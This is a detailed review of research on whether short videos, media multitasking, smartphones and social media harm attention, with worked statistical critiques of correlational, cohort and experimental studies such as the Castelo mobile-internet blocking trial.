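Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious about their results than most people who quoted them. Most of the 71 studies were cross-sectional, so they ask readers to interpret the results carefully. Of those studies, 48% controlled for any confounding variable, most often age and gender, and about 10% controlled for other social media use. With so few controls, we can't tell whether the link is with short videos specifically or with being online a lot. They also accept, as Dolan reports, that people who already have attention problems may be more likely to overuse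 the apps.

### Heavy media multitasking

An older claim about heavy users has been tested more. In 2009 Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner at Stanford University compared people who often use several media at once, such as texting in front of the television, with people who rarely do. Their questionnaire asked, for each of 12 media, how often the person used each of the others at the same time. The two groups were people who scored at least one standard deviation above the average and people who scored at least one below.

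Heavy multitaskers were worse than light multitaskers at ignoring irrelevant things. In one task, participants saw two displays in a row and judged whether one of two red rectangles had changed orientation, ignoring the other shapes. Heavy multitaskers' scores dropped as the number of other shapes rose, while light multitaskers' scores did not. Heavy multitaskers were also slower to switch between tasks, which is surprising given how often they do it. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, identified seven key findings from the study, with an average effect size of 0.95.

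That effect is very large, partly because the study compared extreme groups. If multitasking scores follow a bell curve, the two groups' average scores are about three standard deviations apart, so a d of 0.95 between them corresponds to a correlation of only about .30 in the whole population. The groups were also small, with 15 to 22 people each.

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein obtained the original computer programs and repeated the experiments twice, first with 23 people in Indonesia and then with 30. The second attempt had an average 81% chance of reproducing each finding if the effect was as large as the original. Two of the seven findings were statistically significant. All seven differences pointed the same way as before, but their average effect size was 0.56. With so few people, the experiments could cast doubt on the original effect sizes but could not distinguish a modest effect from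 none, and the statistical evidence for no effect was also weak. Pooling 39 results from the wider literature gave a d of just 0.17. In a passage quoted in the Psychonomic Society's *The good, the bad, and the media multi-tasking*, they say their work gives "reason to question the existence of an association" between media multitasking and distractibility in laboratory tasks.

*“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On* (Parry and le Roux, 2021) pooled 118 results from 46 studies and analyzed questionnaires and tasks separately. The figures below are transformed correlations, which at this size are almost the same as ordinary ones. Positive numbers mean that heavier multitaskers were more distractible.

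| | All aspects of cognitive control | Sustained attention only |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 (45 results) | .20 (22 results) |
| Laboratory tasks | .09 (73 results) | .13 (4 results) |

When Parry and le Roux adjusted for small studies with null results that seemed to be missing, the .09 figure for tasks fell to .03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. According to a summary of the work in The Conversation, heavy multitaskers don't perform worse on laboratory tasks.

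That is too strong for sustained attention, for which only four results existed. Two came from a task in which people press a key in time with a steady beat, and heavier multitaskers were less steady (correlations of .21 and .27). The other two, from a version of the SART and from the Attention Network Test, were practically zero. The confidence interval for the four together runs from −.09 to .36, so the results are consistent with no link or with a link bigger than the one from questionnaires. Ten years after a famous paper, researchers had hardly tested whether heavy multitaskers can stay on a dull task. Reviewers also disagree about the broader evidence. Melina Uncapher and Wagner, one of the original authors, concluded in 2018 that on balance heavier multitaskers do perform worse in several areas.

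Parry and le Roux describe how questionnaires and tasks could both be accurate despite giving different results. Heavy multitaskers may report more lapses because they choose to let themselves be interrupted, but concentrate as well as anyone in a laboratory, where they have nothing else to look at. In that case, the questionnaires reflect a habit, and heavy multitaskers' ability to pay attention is intact.

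### A phone on the desk

The other well-known claim is that a silent phone lying nearby uses up some of its owner's mental capacity because the owner has to resist checking it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning who keeps their phone nearby, so they don't need to compare heavy and light users.

In a 2017 study, Adrian Ward and colleagues asked students to leave their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. Students with the phone on the desk did worst on tests of working memory and reasoning, and those who had left it in another room did best. The second experiment also included a go/no-go test of sustained attention. The phone's location made no difference on that test, so the study gave no evidence that a silent phone harms sustained attention.

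Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda repeated that second experiment and reported in 2022 that the phone's location had no effect on working memory or anything else they measured. In later meta-analyses, Tobias Böttger and colleagues found a small harmful effect overall in 2023, while Andree Hartanto and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024.

In *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, 144 young adults in Greece took the Attention Network Test, half of them with their phone present. The phone made no significant difference, and people who said that phones distracted them did no worse than the rest. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. With about 72 people in each group, the result is uncertain by about 0.33 standard deviations either way, which rules out an effect that large but is too imprecise to show whether there is an effect of 0.15. They would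 have needed roughly 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that. A silent phone probably does very little to most people, but this conclusion doesn't extend to phones that buzz.

### How heavy users could differ without being harmed

#### Reverse causation

Poor attention may lead to heavy use, rather than result from it. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 students have always found it hard to concentrate. They find lectures and textbooks harder than other students do, and 60% of them become heavy viewers, compared with 30% of the other 800. That makes 360 heavy viewers, of whom 120 (33%) have trouble concentrating, and 640 light viewers, of whom 80 (12.5%) do. The correlation between heavy viewing and trouble concentrating is .25, and heavy viewers are more than two and a half times as likely to have trouble, even though the videos have had no effect on anyone's attention.

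Researchers in this field assume the causal direction that suits their theory. *The effect of short-form video addiction on undergraduates' academic procrastination* assumes that addiction weakens attentional control, which leads to procrastination. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* assumes that weak attentional control helps make people vulnerable to addiction, and that a vicious circle may follow. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a single survey can't show which is right. Studies that follow people over time give somewhat better evidence of direction, and experiments give better evidence still. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which a survey found poorer sustained attention among heavier viewers, but an experiment found no significant change after people used short videos.

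#### Shared causes

Something else may cause both the viewing and the poor attention. For example, a student with insomnia may scroll at 2 a.m. because they can't sleep, then be unable to follow a 9 a.m. lecture. If poor sleep correlates at .45 with viewing time and at −.45 with attention, viewing time and attention will correlate at .45 × −.45, or about −.20, without any direct link between them. Nguyen's team found the same correlation for time spent watching.

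*The Relationship Between TikTok Usage and Executive Function* (Golding, Rallison and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 346 American students. Those who used TikTok more reported more problems with executive function, but TikTok use no longer predicted these problems once the researchers adjusted for mental health and problematic social media use in general. TikTok could still contribute to the problems. If it makes some people's social media use problematic, and that use harms executive function, then adjusting for problematic use removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The paper's full title describes problematic use as an intermediate step of this kind. Anxiety might also be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The right adjustment depends on the direction of causation, which a survey can't show.

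#### Inaccurate reports of use

All the studies that Ebster and colleagues reviewed relied on people's own accounts of their viewing rather than device logs. Such accounts are poor measures of actual use, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues found that self-reported and logged media use correlated at only about .38.

Random errors in measuring viewing time would weaken a real link, as noisy test scores do. A true correlation of −.30 between hours watched and attention would shrink to −.30 × .38, or about −.11. This is a problem for Brown's argument that if videos really rotted the brain, we would expect time spent watching to matter at least moderately, because it might matter that much and be badly measured.

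But the errors in self-reported viewing time are probably not random. Suppose two students each watch for 90 minutes a day. One has just failed an exam, blames the phone, and answers "three hours". The other is doing fine and answers "an hour". The data then show the student with worse concentration as the heavier viewer, though both watched the same amount. Errors of this kind create a link where none exists, and they are likely when so many people already believe that their phone has damaged their attention.

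### What a product team can do with a correlation of −.38

Taken at face value, a correlation of −.38 means that differences in use account for about 14% of the variance in attention scores. Out of 100 people who use short videos more than average, about 62 would have below-average attention, compared with 38 out of 100 lighter users. At −.20, the correlation for time spent watching, which is what a company's logs record, the figures are 56 and 44. So a team can't infer from someone's viewing that they have an attention problem.

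The team also can't use the correlation to predict the effect of changing the product. Suppose it caps viewing at an hour a day. If videos cause the entire −.20 correlation, and the cap lowers everyone's viewing by half a standard deviation, attention should rise by about 0.10 standard deviations. If heavy viewers already had poor concentration, it won't rise at all. The team can't tell which feature to fix from a correlation with "short-video use" either, because autoplay, endless scrolling and the recommender system all come in the same app.

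The evidence can help a team decide what to test and on whom. Problematic users are better to study for signs of harm than people who merely watch a lot, partly because the gap in test scores is clearest for them. A team could ask users a few questions about whether they struggle to stop, leaving out any about concentration, and make sure an experiment includes enough people who say they do.

A company that finds no correlation between use and attention in its own data can't conclude that its product is harmless. People on holiday watch more videos and also sleep longer, so the benefit of the extra sleep could hide harm from the extra viewing.

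## What can studies that follow people for years show?

A panel study measures the same people two or more times, months or years apart, so researchers can check whether attention later declined more in those who watched more at the start. This reduces the problem of reverse causation but doesn't eliminate it, and much of the debate over this research is about how much the statistical methods correct for.

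### The cross-lagged model

Psychologists have usually analysed panels with the cross-lagged panel model, which is a pair of equations. With every score standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they are

attention in year 2 = a × attention in year 1 + b × viewing in year 1 + noise

viewing in year 2 = c × viewing in year 1 + k × attention in year 1 + noise

The numbers a and c show how well people keep their places in the ranking. The number b shows whether heavier viewers score lower in year 2 than lighter viewers with the same attention score in year 1. The number k shows whether poor attention predicts heavier viewing later.

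Suppose researchers measure 8,000 teenagers twice, a year apart. Viewing and attention correlate at −.20 in each year. Each measure correlates at .50 with itself a year later, and viewing in year 1 correlates at −.20 with attention in year 2. Then

b = (−.20 − .50 × −.20) / (1 − .20²) = −.10 / .96 ≈ −0.10

If two teenagers had the same attention score in year 1 but one watched one standard deviation more, the heavier viewer would score about 0.10 standard deviations lower in year 2. With 8,000 people, the estimate is about ten times its standard error. If attention in year 1 also correlates at −.20 with viewing in year 2, k is also −0.10, and the researchers could report that more viewing and weaker attention reinforce each other.

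### Usual levels and unusual years

The same correlations would appear if viewing and attention had no effect on each other. Suppose half the variance in each score comes from a person's fixed usual level and half from fluctuations that last only one year. Suppose also that the usual levels of viewing and attention correlate at −.40, perhaps because of temperament, and that the fluctuations are unrelated. Each measure would then correlate at .50 with itself between any two years, and the two measures would correlate at half of −.40, or −.20, within a year or across years.

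Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model gives wrong results in this situation and can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Adjusting for attention in year 1 isn't enough, because half of that score is due to luck that year. A heavy viewer whose score matched a light viewer's in year 1 probably had an unusually good year. In year 2 the heavy viewer's attention falls back to its lower usual level, and the drop appears in the model as an effect of viewing.

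Hamaker and colleagues proposed adding a random intercept, a separate term for each person's usual level:

score = everyone's average that year + the person's usual level + this year's deviation

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. Someone who watches four hours a day every year has a deviation of zero. Someone who usually watches one hour a day but watches two in a particular year has a deviation of plus one for that year. Researchers can test whether teenagers' attention was worse than their own usual level after a year in which they watched more than they usually do. In the invented data it wasn't, and b is zero. The method needs at least three rounds of measurement, because with two, researchers can't tell a usual level from a deviation that lasts.

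Usual levels matter a lot for ADHD symptoms, the outcome that most cohort studies use. In *Longitudinal Associations Between ADHD Symptoms and Cannabis Use in Adolescence*, stable differences between people accounted for about half the variance in symptoms, as in the example. Lucas (2023) argues against the older model in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. The older model still has supporters. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web guide to the random-intercept model, disputes many conclusions of a 2021 comparison of these models by Ulrich Orth and colleagues.

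An estimate of zero from the newer model doesn't rule out steady, long-running harm. If an app harmed a child's attention at age ten and went on doing the same harm every year, it would lower the child's usual level of attention, and that lowering would be removed from the estimate along with the effects of temperament. Neither model accounts for causes that change over time. For example, a teenager who starts sleeping badly at fifteen may watch more and concentrate worse from then on.

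### Media use and ADHD symptoms

Chaelin Ra and colleagues published the best-known early cohort study in 2018. According to MDedge's *Social media use linked to 10% increase in risk*, they followed 2,587 students at ten Los Angeles schools from autumn 2014 to autumn 2016, excluding anyone who already had significant ADHD symptoms. The students reported how often they did each of 14 digital activities, such as checking social media or texting. The researchers counted students as having ADHD symptoms if they reported six or more, according to Vogt on the medical site Consultant360.

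Each additional activity that a student did many times a day was associated with about 10% higher odds of symptoms (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%), after adjusting for other differences. According to figures reprinted by the AAFP, the American family doctors' association, the average symptom rate was 4.6% among the 495 students who did none of the activities that often, 9.5% among the 114 who did seven, and 10.5%, or about five students, among the 51 who did all fourteen.

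Ten per cent higher odds is a small difference in absolute terms, since one more activity takes the rate from 4.6% to about 5.0%. Although the students were generally heavy users, The Conversation's *Research check* notes that the overall rate fell from 6.9% to 5.9% during the study. Excluding students who already had six or more symptoms at the start reduces the risk of reverse causation, but students with five symptoms stayed in, and they may have been both drawn to their phones and likely to reach six. The data also predate TikTok's arrival in the United States.

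Most newer papers draw on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which recruited nearly 12,000 American children aged nine and ten. Samson Nivins and colleagues analysed 8,324 of them over four years. The children reported how many hours they spent on social media, video games and television or videos, and their parents rated their symptoms. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Social media use linked to rising inattentive ADHD symptoms in children* (2026) gives the effect of social media on inattention as 0.03 a year and 0.15 overall. Games and television had no such link with inattention.

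If those units are standard deviations, a child whose social media use is one standard deviation above average would end up at about the 56th percentile for inattention instead of the 50th. That difference is small for one child but could matter across a population. If 10% of children are above a cut-off for symptoms, moving every child up by 0.15 standard deviations would put about 13% above it. This calculation assumes that social media caused the whole link.

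The Karolinska Institutet team thinks the link exists because social media use impairs children's attention. In the university's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025), the neuroscientist Torkel Klingberg blames messages and notifications, and the university adds that children with more symptoms did not go on to use social media more. But *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms* (Thorell, Burén and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 28 studies that followed children over time and found support for links in both directions.

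Jason Nagata and colleagues applied the within-person approach to 11,286 ABCD participants in July 2026. They measured problematic use, meaning loss of control over social media, instead of hours of use. HealthDay's *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* (2026) reports that a year of higher-than-usual problematic use preceded higher parent-rated ADHD symptoms. The effect was 0.08 in each of the last two intervals, when participants were about 14 to 16. Psychiatric News' *Problematic Social Media Use Associated With ADHD* reports that higher symptoms also preceded higher problematic use, but in only one of those intervals.

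This is better evidence than a plain cross-lagged result of the same size, because a stable temperament can't produce it. But the link disappeared when the adolescents rated their own symptoms. Perhaps teenagers don't notice their own inattention, or perhaps parents who are fighting with a fifteen-year-old about the phone start to see that child as inattentive. Parent ratings can't show which explanation is right.

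### Genes and siblings

Attention problems run in families partly because of genes, and the same genes may make children like screens more. Nivins and colleagues therefore adjusted for a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly earlier research linked it to ADHD. Social media use was still associated with attention problems after this adjustment.

That adjustment is incomplete, because a polygenic score captures only a little of the genetic influence on a trait. *Shared Genetic Risk in the Association of Screen Time With Psychiatric Problems* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2023) examined 4,262 ABCD children of European ancestry. Each extra standard deviation of total screen time was associated with 0.10 standard deviations more attention problems a year later. Polygenic scores alone accounted for about 10% of this link. After the researchers corrected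 for how little the scores capture, using heritability estimated from measured genetic variants, the link that remained was no longer statistically significant. With heritability estimated from twins, genes could account for the whole link.

Zhang and colleagues treat the twin figure as an upper bound, and their estimates from measured genetic variants are very imprecise. They also studied total screen time, whereas Nivins and colleagues linked only social media to inattention. So genes may not explain the social media result, but adjusting for a polygenic score hasn't ruled out a genetic explanation.

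Genetic data can also help show whether screens affect attention or attention problems affect screen use, because watching videos can't change the genes a child was born with. A commentary on *Relationships between screen time and childhood attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* describes a study of 1,258 toddlers in which children with higher genetic risk for ADHD were more likely to have rising screen time. This is good evidence that a tendency to ADHD draws children to screens. But it doesn't test whether screens then make attention worse, so it doesn't support the commentary's further conclusion that the influence runs only from ADHD to screens.

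Researchers can compare siblings instead of measuring genes. If a brother scrolls more than his sister and concentrates worse, family income, neighbourhood and the parents' rules are poor explanations, because the two share them. Full siblings also share about half of the genes that vary between people, and identical twins share practically all. Sibling comparisons don't rule out differences specific to one child, such as the brother having been restless since he was three.

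Measurement error also badly affects sibling comparisons. If reported viewing has a reliability of .60 and siblings' reports correlate at .40, the reliability of the difference between them is (.60 − .40) / (1 − .40), or .33, so the estimated effect would be a third of the real one. The problem could be worse in the ABCD data, because many parents of twins gave Zhang's team the same screen time for both children, which leaves no difference to study.

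### Cohorts that tested the children

A few recent ABCD papers use tests, so their results don't depend on what parents notice. In 2025, Nagata and colleagues grouped 6,554 children by how their social media use changed over two years. Children whose use was low but rising scored 1.39 points lower at reading words aloud than those with little or no use, according to HealthDay's *Increasing Social Media Use in Early Teen Years Tied to Cognitive Performance*. The test's norms have a standard deviation of 15, so the gap is about 0.09 standard deviations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research letter on social media use trajectories* (2025), the psychologist Chris Ferguson dismissed effects of this size as probably statistical noise. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in a sample of thousands, but a small difference between the families would be enough to produce it.

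*Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* found a similar pattern in 7,528 children. The group with low but rising use recalled fewer words from a list, even after adjustment for earlier scores, ADHD symptoms and other screen use. People who aren't paying attention won't learn a word list, but many other things also affect memory, so neither paper provides much evidence about attention in particular.

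ABCD does include a test of attention control, a flanker task. Its score combines speed with accuracy (*Executive functions and psychopathology*), so it avoids the subtraction that makes the classic flanker score unreliable. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, a 2026 paper, used the task to examine whether weak control makes social media worse for mental health. The children took it in the same year as the mental health measures, so the paper can't show whether weak control came before heavy use or resulted from it. None of these papers used a long, dull test like gradCPT, so they provide almost no evidence about sustained attention.

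There is even less long-term evidence on conversational AI. No cohort seems to have published results that combine records of chatbot use with attention tests. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews longitudinal research on people and chatbots. The controlled studies it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and mostly relied on participants' own reports of outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. The paper calls for datasets that cover much longer periods. An existing cohort could start cheaply by adding questions about chatbots to its yearly survey, provided it asks what people use them for as well as how often.

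### Roll-outs and bans

Sometimes a product or rule is introduced in different places at different times for reasons that have little to do with people's attention. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and use the places that don't yet have the product or rule as a comparison group.

Suppose 40 schools ban phones this September and another 40 will do so a year later. Pupils in all 80 take gradCPT before September and again the following summer. Average d-prime goes from 2.30 to 2.45 in the schools with the ban and from 2.40 to 2.50 in the others. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two gains:

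(2.45 − 2.30) − (2.50 − 2.40) = 0.05

Comparing the change in scores at schools with and without a phone ban cancels out their different starting levels, along with the effects of growing up, practice at the test and anything that happened nationwide. The estimate assumes that both sets of schools would have improved equally without the ban, which is more believable if their scores moved in parallel in earlier years. This assumption fails if head teachers banned phones because concentration was already getting worse, or if they brought in stricter discipline at the same time. The number of schools also limits precision, however many pupils each one has, because pupils at the same school share its teachers and its bad years.

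Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this kind of comparison for Facebook, which opened to American colleges in stages from 2004. They reported in 2022 that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Nobody seems to have used the same method to test whether a video feed or a chatbot changes attention scores, and most such products now launch nearly everywhere at once.

Since December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* is the protocol for a study that tests adolescents before the law took effect and again 6, 12 and 18 months after. They upload screenshots of their phones' usage reports, which is much better than asking them to estimate their hours. The cognitive task has them repeat digits backwards while looking at pictures, so it measures working memory and control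 more than sustained attention.

The law took effect everywhere on the same day, so there is no region without it to use for comparison. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the law's effect with the effects of 18 months of growing up and of practice. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who are alike in almost everything else, but the younger group would be locked out for only a few weeks before turning 16. Thirteen-year-olds lose access for much longer, but no others their age keep access and could serve as a comparison group.

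### Bursts of tests

Most cohorts test people once a year, so each score depends heavily on the kind of day the participant was having. In a burst design, people take a short test many times over a week or two, then repeat this a year later.

If about 65% of the variance in single four-minute gradCPT scores is stable, a person whose attention hasn't changed will still score differently from one year to the next. In units of the standard deviation of single scores across people, these yearly changes will have a standard deviation of √(2 × .35), or 0.84. Averaging ten sessions each year reduces this to √(2 × .035), or 0.26, if the ups and downs are independent from one session to the next. A real loss of 0.5 would be too small to distinguish from noise in one person's two single tests, but nearly twice the standard deviation of the noise in two ten-session averages.

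Bursts also separate short-lived effects from lasting ones. Researchers can compare a person's scores on mornings after heavy scrolling with their scores on other mornings, then check whether their average for the whole burst is lower than the previous year's. Temperament can't explain a difference between one person's mornings, but a bad week at work can, because it may bring both more scrolling and worse concentration.

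### Three decades of one concentration test

Another approach is to look at whether sustained attention is getting worse across whole populations, instead of following individuals. The best evidence comes from the d2 test, in which people cross out every d with exactly two dashes, on lines that also contain many p's and d's with other numbers of dashes. They get 20 seconds a line, and the test takes eight to ten minutes. The concentration score is the number of correct marks minus the number of wrong ones.

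Andrzejewski and colleagues collected average scores from 287 samples, totaling 21,291 people, and checked whether they changed with the year of testing. Adults' concentration scores rose over time, but the year accounted for only about 5% of the differences between adult samples. The rise was about half as steep in the German-speaking countries, where most of the concentration data come from, and could have been due to chance there.

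Children's concentration scores were flat, but their errors rose and there were signs that they worked faster. Andrzejewski and colleagues suggested that children had become more impulsive in how they take tests, which is roughly what people who worry about video feeds would predict. However, the rise in errors was based on about 33 samples and did not appear in the German-speaking ones. Children who had come to care less about an unpaid test would also work faster and make more mistakes.

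These scores can't show whether a particular product does harm. Suppose a feed lowers attention by 0.2 standard deviations in the 30% of adults who use it heavily, which lowers the population average by 0.06. If better schooling and other changes raise scores by 0.10 over the same ten years, the average still rises by 0.04. If the average fell instead, the cause could be later bedtimes or a change in who volunteers for psychology studies. The researchers' only measure of technology was the share of each country's population that had been online in the past three months, which counts someone who checks the weather the same as someone who scrolls for five hours. The data also stop in 2021, only a few years after short-video apps became popular outside China.

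The trend counts against the claim that everyone's capacity to concentrate had collapsed by 2021. A fall of half a standard deviation in adults would probably be visible in these data.

*Cross-temporal meta-analysis of Trail Making Test performance (1953-2024)* reports rising scores on a test in which people join numbered and lettered circles in order as fast as they can. In *Assessing the Flynn effect on attention test performance in Austrian conscripts (2010-2022)*, Bugelnig, Gruber and colleagues (2025) studied the attention tests that Austrian men take when the army calls them up. Conscripts are a better source than volunteers for this purpose because the army tests young men whether or not they are interested in psychology, although it leaves out women.

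## What happens to attention when phone or feed use is changed by experiment?

An experiment can isolate the effect of one product, which population trends can't. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on phones and sustained attention. The trial gives some support to the causal claim in the paper's title, but less than most retellings suggest.

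### Two weeks without mobile internet

The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users with an average age of 32 from the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An app called Freedom blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks, over both Wi-Fi and mobile data. They could still call and text, and could use the internet, including TikTok, on a laptop or tablet.

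The researchers randomly assigned 242 people to start the block straight away and 225 to start it two weeks later. For the first two weeks, the second group was a waitlist control, meaning people who carry on as usual while they wait for the treatment. Then the groups swapped, which makes this a crossover trial. Participants took a five-minute gradCPT at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. The average d-prime scores were:

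| | Start | Week two | Week four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1–2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked in weeks 3–4 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group's score rose over its two weeks without mobile internet, by 0.16 and 0.19, and both rises were statistically significant. The waiting group's dip of 0.04 was well within what chance could produce. In a five-minute test, a rise of 0.16 corresponds to about two fewer wrong presses on mountains.

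### How large was the gain?

Castelo and colleagues pooled both groups' before-and-after scores and got an effect size of 0.23 by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of people's gains. The usual d, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores themselves (about 0.8 here), is 0.20.

A before-and-after figure also has no control group, so it includes anything that would have happened without the block. The clean randomised comparison is the one at week two, when one group had spent a fortnight with the block and the other hadn't. The gap was

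2.91 − 2.81 = 0.10

Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.29, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. But the blocked group had started 0.10 behind. Subtracting each group's starting score gives

(2.91 − 2.75) − (2.81 − 2.85) = 0.20

The best estimate lies between these two. The groups differed at the start only by chance, partly because some people were having a good or bad day, and that part of the gap wouldn't carry over to the next test. The spread of gains in the trial implies a retest correlation of about .64, so a gap of about 0.06 should have remained at week two without any block. Adding that back gives an estimate of 0.16 (confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.32), or 0.2 standard deviations, which is fairly weak evidence of a benefit.

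The paper's abstract also reports that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: attention, mental health and well-being. But if each score independently had an even chance of rising, 87.5% of people (1 − 0.5³) would be expected to improve on at least one. On attention alone, 59% of the blocked group and 46% of the waiting group had improved by week two (p = 0.062).

The trial also can't show whether the gain lasts. At week four, two weeks after getting its internet back, the first group scored 2.85, which was 0.10 above its starting score. That could be a lasting benefit, practice at the test or chance. By then the other group was finishing its own block, so no group remained that had never been blocked. The first group was also still using its phones less than before, averaging 265 minutes a day at week four, compared with 314 at the start and 161 during the block.

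### Who kept to the block, and who went missing

Of the 467 people, 266 set up the block, and 119 (25.5%) kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days, the compliance standard the team had set in advance. Comparing only those 119 with the waiting group would have the same flaw as the booster comparison in the ACTIVE trial, because people who can manage ten days without mobile internet are probably more conscientious and may also try harder on a dull test.

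An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in their assigned group. Suppose 100 people are offered a block, 25 of them use it and gain 4 points each, and the other 75 gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. That is a fair estimate of the effect of offering a block, but it understates the effect of using one. Dividing by the share who used the block (1/0.25) recovers the 4 points, provided the block had no effect on everyone else.

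In the study by Castelo and colleagues, the gain doesn't seem to have been limited to people who complied with the block. They made up about 38% of those who finished all three surveys. If only they had benefited, their effect would have needed to be about 0.6 to produce the pooled average of 0.23, but it was 0.26. Castelo and colleagues take this as a sign that cutting down is enough. Phone records give some support, because nearly everyone in the first group who uploaded screenshots at all three points had cut their use, but only 92 of the group's 242 members uploaded them. Part of the gain may also have come from something other than the block, such as trying harder on the second test, which people could do whether or not they had kept their phones offline.

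A strict intention-to-treat analysis also includes people who drop out. Castelo and colleagues kept people who ignored the block, but their main analysis was a complete-case analysis, which leaves out anyone without a valid score at all three points. The attention result therefore uses data from 131 of the 242 people in the first group and 113 of the 225 in the second, or 52% of those randomised. The people who dropped out had scored lower at the start (2.53, against 2.79 for those who stayed).

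Similar numbers of people left each group, and the team found no sign that the groups lost different kinds of people. An analysis of all the available data also gave consistent results, so the comparison among people who stayed is probably sound. The block's effect on everyone is harder to estimate. If the 111 people missing from the first group would have gained nothing, the average gain across all 242 would be 0.16 × 131/242, or about 0.09 (0.11 standard deviations).

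The researchers also discarded 38 attempts at the test (3.6%) in which the participant pressed nothing for more than ten seconds. If the block made such long lapses less common, this rule would have hidden some of its benefit.

### Other reasons for a higher score

Participants knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% rated their motivation to cut back at 5 or more out of 7. Expectancy effects are therefore a real possibility, and a waitlist control does little about them because people still waiting have no reason to expect improvement yet.

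On the trial's questionnaire, participants rated how often their attention lapsed, from 1 to 6. Over the first two weeks, the blocked group's average fell from 3.50 to 2.68. The waiting group's fell from 3.55 to 3.33, more than a quarter as much, although nothing on their phones had changed. The waiting group's d-prime did not rise, which supports the team's argument that an objective test is harder to shift by belief alone. But gradCPT scores depend on effort, and people who have just given up mobile internet for two weeks have more reason to try hard than people who haven't started.

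*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, an experiment on well-being, compared participants who restricted their digital media with a group that restricted water. An active control like this would also help in tests of sustained attention, but nobody seems to have combined the two.

Castelo and colleagues also examined how the block might have worked. During the block, people reported more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature, less time consuming media, stronger self-control, closer social connections and about 17 minutes more sleep a night. These changes statistically accounted for most of the gains in well-being and mental health, but none of them accounted for the gain in d-prime. This counts somewhat against the idea that phones weaken attention mainly by reducing sleep, though an effect this small is hard to attribute to separate causes. The researchers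 suggest that people without a constant source of distraction get more practice at focusing on one thing, but the trial didn't test this. People with more ADHD symptoms at the start didn't gain noticeably more on gradCPT.

The blocked group may also have scored higher because phones interrupted them less during the test. People had 48 hours to take it, and some may have done so while the block was still running. In the daily phone tests described earlier, an interruption lowered scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the block cut the share of interrupted sessions from 25% to 10%, average scores would rise by 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which is about a quarter of the gain.

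### "Ten years younger"

Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to ten years of age-related decline on gradCPT, and to about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. The first comparison has been repeated much more widely than the trial's other numbers. AARP, the American organisation for older people, told readers that participants' attention spans had improved as if they had "subtracted a decade from their age". ConsumerAffairs' *A two-week social media break may help reverse years of “brain rot”* described the improvement as roughly equivalent to reversing ten years of normal cognitive decline. The trial blocked the whole mobile internet, not just social media, and it measured one ability, sustained attention, with one test.

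The comparison to ten years of age-related decline describes only the size of the effect, and ten years of decline is not much, because gradCPT scores fall slowly in later life. The comparison also doesn't suit the trial's participants, whose average age was 32. In the large online gradCPT study by Fortenbaugh and colleagues, d-prime was still rising slowly at that age and didn't peak until about 43, so being ten years younger would, if anything, slightly lower a typical participant's score.

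A person's attention normally varies by much more than this gain. For the man Rosenberg tested 30 times, the standard deviation between sessions was about five times the average gain in the trial.

### Cutting back on particular apps

No independent team seems to have published a replication of the Castelo trial. The closest earlier experiment with objective tests is van Wezel, Abrahamse and Vanden Abeele (2021), *Does a 7-day restriction on the use of social media improve cognitive functioning?* They randomly assigned 76 students to cut their time on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube by either 50% or 10% for a week. The 10% group was the control, and its small cut was meant to make those students feel part of an experiment too. Everyone took the SART and a ten-minute task of clicking a mouse in time with 450 beeps, where unsteady timing is a sign of lapses in attention.

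The control group cut its use by 38%, far more than the researchers had asked, which spoiled the comparison with the other group, which cut its use by 57%. Total phone time fell by about the same amount in both groups, 15% and 13%, which means many people had moved to other apps. The groups did not differ on either attention task.

Participants did report fewer everyday slips, such as going to the fridge for milk and coming back with juice. Averaged over both groups, their rating of how often they made such slips fell from 3.78 to 2.93 on a seven-point scale, while their performance on the tasks stayed flat. A study with only the questionnaire and no control group would have reported a large benefit.

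van Wezel and colleagues then ignored the groups and checked whether people who had cut back more had improved more. They hadn't. The paper describes this as intention-to-treat, but it is close to the opposite, because it sorts people by what they chose to do. The trial was also small. Assuming a retest correlation of .65, its comparison between groups is uncertain by about 0.35 standard deviations either way, so it could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Castelo and colleagues found.

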